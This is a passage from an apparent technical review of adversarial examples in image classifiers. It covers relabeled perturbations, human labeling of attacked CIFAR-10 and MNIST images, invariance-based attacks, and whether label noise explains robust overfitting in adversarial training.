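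Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many of those made by standard attacks do. They took the new result as support for a link between learning and transfer. In the original experiments, network designs that learned more from the relabeled images were also fooled more often by attacks made on the first network. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because they do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them do not learn useful features.

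### Distillation, dimples and shortcuts

Besides the perturbations, the labels may also carry information, because they come from a trained network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabeled images reached 49.7%. Wallace attributes this to distillation, the transfer of what one network has learned to another through its outputs. For example, if the original network classifies a horse on grass as a frog because the background is green, a new network can learn from that label to associate green with frogs.

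Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this description, but they argue that distillation can produce good test accuracy only if the features it transfers are useful. Nakkiran's examples support this argument, because a new network learns almost nothing about the target classes from them, even though their labels also match the attacked network's predictions. Fowl and colleagues ran a control that suggests how much matching labels contribute by themselves. They used a CIFAR-10 network to label photographs of house numbers. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images and labels reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance but far below the 78.98% for relabeled adversarial images.

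The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues provides a geometric explanation. In that model, an attack pushes a cat image down through the decision boundary to the guacamole side. A new network trained on this image with the label "guacamole" has to place its boundary above the image. If the boundary passes just above it, the original cat is higher still, on the cat side. The same reasoning works in reverse for guacamole, so the new network can classify both correctly without seeing a correct label. However, Nakkiran's perturbations also cross the first network's boundary, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify unmodified images. To account for this, the model would need to add that networks share some directions away from the data but not others.

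In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are. They tested another dataset designed by Ilyas and colleagues instead of relabeled adversarial examples. To make each image in it, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until its features inside a standard network matched those of, say, a cat image, and labeled it "cat". A network they trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Matching features inside an adversarially trained network instead gives a corresponding dataset with robust features.

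They trained networks on both sets with three methods that use no labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Then they fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the robust set preserved at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while the non-robust set preserved only 31% in the worst case. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

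This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not contradict it. A faint pattern can predict a label well and still be of little help in filling in a missing part of a picture, and training without labels does not particularly favour learning it. Non-robust features are useful under the definition, which is based only on correlation with the label, but they do not seem to be part of what makes an image of a cat recognisable in general.

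### Why networks can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that relabelling can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are almost perpendicular to one another as vectors. Under these conditions, the network's decision on an input $z$ depends only on the sign of

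$$B(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \,(x_n \cdot z)$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. The network chooses the class whose training images $z$ resembles more. The best perturbation of $x_n$ toward a target $t_n$ is then

$$\eta_n = \epsilon\, t_n\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

This is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class's images added and the other's subtracted. It looks like noise because thousands of images overlap in it, but it points from one class toward the other.

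A new network trained on the perturbed images with the labels $t_n$ decides by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{B(z)}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights. The left term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels, and the right term from the perturbations. The right term always has the same sign as $B(z)$, so it reproduces the first network's decision. When the targets are random, the contributions to the left term mostly cancel, while those to the right term add up.

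Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular training images of equal length and weight, and a test image that slightly resembles every image of its own class. Even if each perturbation covers a tenth of the distance to the decision boundary, the right-hand term is about ten times as large as the typical left-hand term. The result can fail to hold for a test image that closely resembles a few training images, because their random labels then matter more.

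The theorem's proof requires a very small perturbation budget, which must shrink as the number of images grows. In the example, the limit is smaller than the distance to the boundary, so the perturbations it allows would not change the first network's predictions on its training images. The theorem also assumes random targets. Under the cyclic rule, which gives every image the opposite label when there are two classes, the two terms in the example would cancel exactly when the perturbations reached the boundary. Beyond it, the perturbations would dominate if the formula still held.

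The same researchers relaxed most of these assumptions in a second proof. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allow any distribution of data, any budget and any training time, and they use an ordinary one-step gradient attack. In return, they require a hidden layer so wide that training hardly changes which of its units respond to a given input. In the simplest case, the perturbation of $x_n$ is parallel to

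$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time and $\xi_n$ is a remainder that matters less as training time and input dimension grow. For the ReLU activation, $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit responds to both images. Training images similar to $x_n$ therefore have more influence on its perturbation.

The theorem guarantees that the two networks agree on an input $z$ only when $z$ is far enough from the boundaries of two functions that approximate the networks, and these functions have the same sign at $z$. How often this happens depends on the data. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension, and this square is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 images, although around 100 units were enough in experiments with 100-dimensional artificial data. Both proofs also describe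 perturbations as mixtures of raw training images, and the theory does not cover the more complex patterns that deep networks respond to.

Experiments with deeper networks agreed with the original results. In their earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on relabeled CIFAR-10 images and reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with cyclic ones. The random targets excluded the original class, so every label was wrong. When the perturbations were confined to a few pixels, accuracy with random targets was still 54.9%.

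### Why a useful label need not be true

These experiments show that the shift in feature space reflects more than a peculiarity of the attacked network. The perturbation that moves a cat image near the deer mean usually carries information about the class "deer", in the sense that other networks can learn a pattern from it and then detect that pattern in real photographs of deer.

The perturbations carry information about whatever the attacked network learned, which need not be true. Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of pure noise with random labels. They then perturbed new noise images toward random targets and trained a second network on these alone. With enough images and dimensions, the second network reproduced the original random labels for 99% of the first network's training images.

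A pattern that predicts a class in natural photographs is not enough to establish what a perturbed image shows. The deer pattern is evidence of a deer in ordinary photographs, but in the cyclic dataset the attack added it only to pictures of cats, so anyone who knew the procedure would take it as evidence of a cat. How well a label works in training is also a poor guide to whether it is true. The label "deer" helps a network classify other images, although it is false for every image that carries it. The inherited labels in the experiment of Fowl and colleagues matched what the pictures showed, but training on them led to an accuracy of 6.25%.

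## When people relabel adversarial examples

Asking people to classify a perturbed image gives its oracle label directly, whereas the inherited label and the attack label can be assigned without anyone looking at the image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early test in which 349 online participants could still recognise most altered MNIST digits, which supported the inherited label. Attacks on today's most robust networks more often change what people see.

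### Images that fooled the most robust network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on their own CIFAR-10 network, the RobustBench leader described earlier. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three team members then sorted those attacked images into the ten classes at their own pace, rating their confidence in each choice as low or high. Afterwards they did the same for the original versions.

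On average, people chose the inherited label for about 64% of the attacked images that the network misclassified. If they had also been right about the 7,371 images that it classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. People therefore also seem unable to get a perfect score on the benchmark. GPT-4, which received similar instructions, chose the inherited label for 44.12% of the misclassified images, which implies an overall accuracy of 85.31%.

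The attack did not cause all of the missing 9.5 percentage points. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. Many of these images were already hard, and the network had misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack. If people would make the same errors with or without the attack, those errors account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points.

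Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters, one of them GPT-4, chose the inherited label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of those that fooled the network and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack label describes what people saw better than the inherited label does. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

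Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the accuracy, because the raters looked only at images the network had misclassified.

The team also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the human figure. But the paper fits two curves that cover data of varying quality, and under its formula for converting loss to accuracy, they level off at about 90% and 87%. The human and network limits also measure different things, because the attack targeted the network, not the raters. An attack designed to fool a particular person might lower that person's accuracy further.

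Invalid images can also arise during training. In one example, the ten-step attack used for adversarial training turned a picture of a horse into one that people could take for a horse, a dog or something in between. Training with the one-hot label inherited from the original picture would still teach the model that the image is certainly a horse.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports two similar cases from a different kind of defence, which combines predictions from many layers of one network. Attacks within 8/255 changed its answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on another. When Fort showed both images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most agreed with the attack label. He had picked the images as illustrations, so they don't show how common such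 cases are.

How people label adversarial examples depends heavily on which network the perturbations were computed against. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each perturbed photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Small perturbations computed against a standard network barely affected their answers, but perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original class at an $\ell_2$ budget of 30. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, shifts each color value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale, five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

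Whether people still give an image its original label also depends on the type of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that covers photographs with geometric masks. Six people with no time limit classified more than 93% of the images correctly at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of some models fell sharply even at the easy level. The masks were plainly visible, but the photographs' original labels remained correct.

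### When the class changes and the prediction does not

Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would agree with the network on the 7,371 images it classified correctly, but they might not. An attack can produce an invariance-based adversarial example, an input $x'$ close to $x$ for which the oracle label has changed but the model's prediction has not. A benchmark that uses inherited labels counts this prediction as correct, even though the image now shows something else.

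A classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its answer, but its answer also stays the same when the true label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a less obvious example based on the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues. Their classifier computes a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and its accuracy on ordinary test points is nearly 100%. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ten ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". For a typical point, this takes a change of length 0.70. The same flaw allows the opposite attack, in which a point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier's answer changes to "inner".

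Tramèr and colleagues looked for such examples among handwritten digits. For each test image, their program took training images of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and found the closest match. It then changed the test image to look more like this match, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Neither method used a model, so the images could later be used to test any classifier.

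Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a class other than the original. For unaltered digits, all the raters agreed on 98 out of 100 and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so the alteration almost certainly caused any disagreement about an altered digit.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
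|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These success rates are conservative because they exclude images that split the raters evenly, even though the inherited label no longer describes those images well. The gap between the methods at 0.4 also shows that a weak search can make a budget look safe. An attack that limited the number of changed pixels rather than the size of each change succeeded on 55% of images, changing an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

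Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the digits whose class had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Another defended classifier came with a proof that at least 87% of test images would keep their correct label under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at this budget, this classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement with the original image's label, which can differ from the label people give the changed image.

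A budget that is too large forces errors of this kind. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the smallest change that gives it another recognisable class is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the oracle and $\bot$ means that people see no valid class. If the budget exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it allows at least one image that people would put in another class. A model that is robust throughout the budget must give that image the label $y$, which is wrong. A smaller budget avoids this but leaves the model exposed to larger changes that do not affect the class, such as a slight shift of the whole picture.

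A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had it could classify an image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

For photographs, the safe budget differs from image to image. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* shows CIFAR-10 examples in which low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. The paper treats a budget of 8/255 as always safe, 16/255 as sometimes enough to change the class, and 32/255 as often enough to do so. The 727 invalid images suggest that even 8/255 is too large for some pictures, at least when the attack targets a very robust network.

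At still larger distances, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of what an image shows. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 images by an $\ell_2$ length of 16, about nine times the maximum that 8/255 allows, while keeping the attacked network's prediction correct. That network remained almost fully confident, but a second network classified only 48.5% of the images correctly. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and model accuracy. Random noise of the same length hid the objects even more thoroughly, so the attack is not an especially efficient way to make an image unrecognisable.

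### Training against both kinds

A network that resists both kinds of attack must ignore some changes and respond to others of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST. This made networks agree with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

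In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained directly on such digits. They generated 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' program and labeled each with the most common choice of ten people. The table shows accuracy on ordinary digits, on 100 PGD examples, and on the handmade digits with their human labels.

| Training | Ordinary digits | PGD examples | Digits with a changed class |
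|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together gave the best compromise, although a specialised network did better on each kind alone. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on altered digits with the labels of the starting images, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when they used human labels. Results fluctuated during training, and one earlier stage of the combined run reached 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack. Small differences are unreliable because there were only about 100 test images of each kind.

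*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a loss term based on distances between examples in feature space. It reports higher accuracy on digits whose class had changed, with little drop in accuracy on FGSM examples. FGSM takes only one step, so accuracy on its examples is a weak test of robustness.

On photographs, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* avoids human labeling by choosing attacks that tend either to preserve an image's apparent class or to change it. Its method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, gradually raises the perturbation bound to 16/255. In the last quarter of training, it alternates between two attacks. One penalizes visible changes, and the network learns to make the same prediction as on the clean image. The other has no such penalty and may make a frog look partly like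 a deer, so the network is allowed to shift its prediction partway toward deer.

With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 56.17% to 58.04% over a strong earlier method, with almost no change in clean accuracy. At 16/255, against attacks that usually preserve the class, robust accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. These gains suggest that treating the two kinds of example differently helps in training, but they do not show that the network's predictions on altered images match human labels, because the method uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle.

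### Exact labels for artificial curves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* uses a dataset of artificial curves called Squiggles, which needs no human raters because a program can check whether a curve crosses itself. An attacker can change the list of numbers that generates a curve instead of changing its pixels, and the program then computes the new curve's correct label.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these pictures reached 98.75% accuracy. The most effective attack on the underlying numbers lowered accuracy only to 94.8%, measured against the recomputed labels. Larger changes altered the correct label more often but caused fewer errors, partly because they sometimes made a curve easier to classify. The remaining errors were mostly on curves close to the true boundary, where a crossing is hard to see.

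Attacks on the pixels were far more damaging. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The rule cannot label these images because almost none of them correspond to a curve the generator could draw. The paper instead uses the label of the original curve and measures how far that curve is from the true boundary. The curves behind the errors were no closer to the boundary than ordinary curves. Only about 6% lay within the smallest distance tested, so more than nine in ten errors were inexcusable by this standard.

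After training with strong random noise, the same network design scored 92.84% under the same attack. Its remaining errors resembled ordinary test errors, about half of which lay within that smallest distance. The excusable share of errors therefore rose from about 6% to about half. This happened because most of the inexcusable errors disappeared, while excusable errors only went from roughly 5% of all images to 4%.

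The same effect could contribute to the high proportion of invalid images in the CIFAR-10 study. A standard network misclassifies every attacked image, so ambiguous images would make up only a small part of its errors. They make up a larger part as a network learns to classify the clear images correctly. Perturbations made against robust networks are also more likely to change what people see, and the CIFAR-10 study does not separate the two causes.

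### Whether robust networks share human categories

If robust networks had the same class boundaries as people, their predictions could replace human labels. Reznik and colleagues tested whether the boundaries match, using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. They searched the inputs of an image generator for images that one robust ImageNet network would confidently classify as, say, a lion and another as a race car. The generator kept the images fairly natural, but they did not have to be within any perturbation budget of a real photograph.

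The search produced 1,008 images from the six possible pairs of four robust networks. Ten of sixty raters judged each image, choosing between the two classes and stating how certain they were. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images from its pairs. An individual's answer matched the majority choice of the other raters 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% even when people said they were certain.

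The average agreement had to be 50% because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. A single network could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where human choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached at least 85.5%. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to human judgment than the others, but it does not measure how far they were from it in general.

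Networks that were not used to design an image provide a better measure of agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks, whose labels matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's labels matched 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to human judgment.

So a robust network can respond to some of the same changes as people but place its class boundaries elsewhere. Adversarial training constrains a network only near the training images, and these pictures could be far from any of them. The study is a reason not to use a robust network's prediction as the oracle label, but it does not measure how often people would reject an inherited label at 4/255.

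### Counting votes

Human raters can show which class most people see in a particular image made with a particular attack and budget. Comparing the attacked image with its original helps separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of recognising a blurry 32 × 32 picture. The proportion of invalid images is harder to generalise. The 7% figure for CIFAR-10 comes from one network, and the raters were three colleagues who knew the purpose of the study.

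Forced choice adds noise, because a person who sees no object must still name one. Suppose four raters can only narrow an unclear attacked image down to three animals, one of which is the inherited class. If they guess independently, there is a 41% chance that at least two will pick that class, which is enough for the image to count as valid under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule. Borji's test included a "cannot tell" option, which reduces this problem.

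Estimating the true label distribution from votes requires many more people. If nine in ten viewers would call an image a cat, three raters will all say "cat" 73% of the time. If only seven in ten would, all three will still say "cat" 34% of the time. Estimating a share near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 raters per image. Even then, as in the earlier toy problem, people's answers need not match the true label distribution.

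## The argument that adversarial training contains label noise

During adversarial training, a network's robustness usually peaks partway through and then declines. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best epoch to 41.84% at the last, while its accuracy on clean test images rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, do no better than stopping early.

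Dong, Liu and Shang trace this robust overfitting to the labels that adversarial examples inherit from the original images. They argue that an attack shifts an image's true label distribution from $P(Y \mid x)$ to $P(Y' \mid x')$ while its assigned label stays the same. The training set then contains wrong labels, which make networks overfit more.

### From a shifted distribution to wrong labels

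They measure the shift with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of classes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\|P - Q\|_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |P(j) - Q(j)|$$

If an attack changes 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

The first step of the argument imagines an attacker who knows the true probabilities. Let $f_y(x)$ be the true probability of the original label $y$. The attacker moves $x$ a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction in which $f_y$ falls fastest. The shift is then at least

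$$\|P(Y \mid x) - P(Y' \mid x')\|_{TV} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

where $L$ limits how fast $f_y$ can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature within the budget. The attack lowers $f_y$ by roughly $\epsilon$ times its slope, so the proof needs a minimum slope. At the nearest input where $f_y = 1$, the slope is zero. That input must be at least $(1 - f_y(x))/L$ away from $x$, and over this distance the curvature builds up a slope.

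Suppose the probability of "cat" is 1 for a perfectly clear picture and falls in proportion to the square of the distance from it, reaching 0.9 at a distance of ten budgets. An attack that moves the image one budget farther lowers the probability to 0.879. The true shift is 2.1 percentage points, and the bound guarantees about 0.4 of them.

The second step connects distributions to labels. Dong, Liu and Shang define label noise $p_e$ as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true label, which they treat as a random draw from the true label distribution. Two random labels differ at least as often as the total variation distance between their distributions. For $N$ training examples, $p_e$ is therefore at least the average distance between the assigned and true distributions, minus a sampling error of

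$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this error is only 0.006.

They assume that the original dataset has no labelling errors, so its labels follow $P(Y \mid x)$. Adversarial training copies these labels to images whose distribution is now $P(Y' \mid x')$. Combining the two steps gives their main theorem:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1 - q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

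Here $q$ is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned labels. The first term grows with the budget and shrinks as data quality improves. Dong, Liu and Shang use this to explain why robust overfitting fades at small budgets and on images that robust networks classify confidently. But the second term grows with the square of the budget, so beyond some point a larger budget weakens the guarantee, even if the actual noise keeps rising.

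Their example shows how a small shift could matter. If an attack on many copies of a picture that certainly shows a cat moved 10% of the probability evenly to the nine other classes, the total variation distance would be 0.1, and about 10% of the inherited labels would be wrong by this definition. In a training set of 50,000 images, that would be about 5,000 labels.

These errors differ from ordinary labelling mistakes. "Cat" is still the most probable class for every copy, and nobody could pick out the 5,000 wrong labels. The copies also all have the same label. If annotators had mislabelled 10% of them, the training set would contain nearly identical pictures with contradictory labels, which a network could fit only by memorising tiny differences. Attacks could create such contradictions by making pictures from different classes more alike, for example if perturbed cats and perturbed dogs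 became nearly identical but kept their different labels. Knowing the total variation distance isn't enough to tell whether this happens.

### The conditions of the theorem

The bound is never positive when $f_y(x) = 1$, so the theorem does not guarantee any label noise for images whose class is certain. The example starts with such an image, so its shift is an assumption that does not follow from the theorem.

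The curvature condition causes a further problem. Dong, Liu and Shang define $\sigma_m$ as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and require it to be positive, so $f_y$ must curve upwards in every direction. But a probability cannot curve upwards at a peak of 1, so the condition fails on part of the path that the proof uses. Taking $\sigma_m$ as the smallest amount of curvature, upwards or downwards, fixes simple cases such as the squared-distance example, but the condition is still demanding. If the probability does not change in just one of the 3,072 directions, $\sigma_m$ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

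Real attackers use a trained network $f_\theta$, because they do not know the true probabilities. The second version of the theorem accounts for this with the triangle inequality:

$$\|P(Y \mid x) - P(Y' \mid x')\|_{TV} \;\ge\; \|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x')\|_{TV} - e(x) - e(x')$$

where $e$ is the total variation distance between the network's output and the true distribution. Suppose an attack changes a standard network's output from certain "cat" to certain "dog", while the true distribution stays at certain "cat". The first term on the right is 1, but so is the error $e(x')$, and the bound is zero. The argument works only if the network is nearly right about the perturbed image.

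Dong, Liu and Shang prove that, for most training images, an adversarially trained network satisfies

$$e \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa N_r K}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} + \Big(\Big(\frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{K}\Big)L_\theta + L\Big)r$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $L_\theta$ limits how fast the network's output changes, and $N_r$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the training images. The radius must be at least the attack budget, and $\kappa \ge 1$ determines how many images the guarantee covers. The proof uses the average of the labels inside each ball as an estimate of the true distribution, so each ball must contain many images.

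For ten classes, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 1$, the square root falls to 0.1 only if the average ball contains about 1,800 images. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are almost always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so a ball whose radius equals the budget rarely contains more than one class and probably often contains a single image. With one image per ball, the square root is 4.3, which exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Larger balls contain more images, but the other term grows with $r$. Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate and that learning the true distribution of individual examples is an open problem. The corrected training targets they propose rely on the same approximation.

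### Which label is noisy

The theorem applies to any $P(Y \mid x)$ that meets its conditions, so what counts as noise depends on the chosen distribution. If $P(Y \mid x)$ is the share of people who would choose each class, a change that nobody can perceive does not alter it, so the mismatch is zero and adversarial training adds no label noise. This does not contradict the first bound, which concerns an attacker who follows the human probabilities.

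Some attacks change what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images for 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, but those came from attacks on an unusually robust network. Attacks on the less robust networks used in ordinary adversarial training probably change people's answers less, so visible label noise may be limited to a small share of images.

If $P(Y \mid x)$ instead comes from the rule that generated the natural data, label noise can be severe even when the attack doesn't visibly change the input. In the earlier toy problem with strong and weak features, almost every inherited label would count as wrong after the attack. But correcting those labels would teach the network to follow the weak features, which adversarial training should prevent.

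A third choice is the distribution of attacked images paired with their inherited labels. Under this distribution, the inherited labels are correct by definition, though they may still be hard to predict from the perturbed images. Robust accuracy measures agreement with these same labels, so a network that predicts them well scores well, whatever class probabilities the images would have in natural data.

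### Fixed training sets and very long training

Adversarial training changes its images at every step, which makes the effect of the labels hard to isolate. To avoid this, Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and kept the original labels. They then gave a wide ResNet 1,000 epochs of standard training on this fixed set. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell, rose markedly and later fell again, while training without perturbations produced no overfitting.

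The team also found no overfitting when it added Gaussian noise at a level of 80/255, which was strong enough to make the test error comparable. Low image quality is therefore not enough to explain the result.

The experiment does not establish that the perturbed images had become ambiguous to people. It used a budget of 16/255, which can change the visible class of some CIFAR-10 images, so the result is weak evidence about the usual 8/255. Fixed perturbations can also pair a pattern from one class with the label of another, as in the poisoning experiment of Fowl and colleagues. The image and label then conflict without a change that people would notice. Gaussian noise contains no such patterns.

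Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, ran a similar test throughout adversarial training. At successive checkpoints, they used the current network to perturb both the training and the test images. They then trained a new network on the perturbed training set, using standard training, and measured its error on the perturbed test set. The perturbation budget stayed at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for a ten-class version of ImageNet.

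| Dataset | Checkpoints | Error of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 to 120 | 3.6% to 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 to 120 | 19% to 48.99% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 20 to 60 | 21.65% to 38.52% |

The rise coincided with the start of robust overfitting. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low. Weight decay reduced both the error of the new networks and the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

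The budget alone cannot explain these results, because it never changed. Tian and Mao attribute them to what they call local dispersion. They started PGD from pairs of random points near the same image and measured how far apart the resulting adversarial examples were. As training continued, the examples in each pair moved farther apart, even though on average they were closer to the original image. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorises its training data, so attacks on similar images go in different directions. They also prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the dispersion, but a larger upper bound does not prove that the gap itself grows.

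The low errors at early checkpoints may have a simpler cause. The attack uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, even in the test set, so a new network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. More varied perturbations would make this harder, and the rising error would then partly reflect that difficulty rather than an increase in wrong labels.

The remaining evidence from Dong, Liu and Shang comes from very long training runs. With a constant learning rate, the robust test error of a large network fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, and that of a small network only fell. Networks in standard training show the same dependence on size, but often only when many of the labels are wrong. This resemblance supports the label-noise account, though other kinds of hard-to-fit data might produce the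 same curve.

Robust overfitting also occurs with TRADES, which applies the inherited label only to the clean image. Dong, Liu and Shang found that a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell by 2.97 percentage points from the best epoch to the last with TRADES, and by 5.93 points with ordinary adversarial training. The smaller fall would be expected if one-hot labels on perturbed images were harmful. TRADES only partly avoids the problem, because it trains the model's prediction on the perturbed image to match its prediction on the clean image, which approaches the one-hot label during training.

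### Memorising hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues also call one-hot labels noisy, but they trace the noise to particular images. Some examples lie naturally close to the decision boundary, so a network should not be certain about their perturbed versions, even if the dataset's original labels are all correct. On this account, the network first learns the easy examples. After the learning rate falls, it memorises one-hot labels for the hard ones and becomes less robust on new images.

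Two findings are cited as evidence that adversarial training contains label noise. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, and the same images were hard for separately trained networks. Two networks' rankings of the training images by adversarial loss had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means that they put a random pair of images in the same order about 92% of the time. This consistency shows that difficulty depends on the image, but an image can be hard without having an unsuitable label.

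In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10. When they removed the hard images, those with a large loss, shortly before overfitting normally begins, the network still overfitted. When they excluded images with a small loss from the start, it did not. They conclude that overfitting comes from examples that have become so easy that the attack no longer challenges the network. Tian and Mao note that this appears to conflict with the memorisation account.

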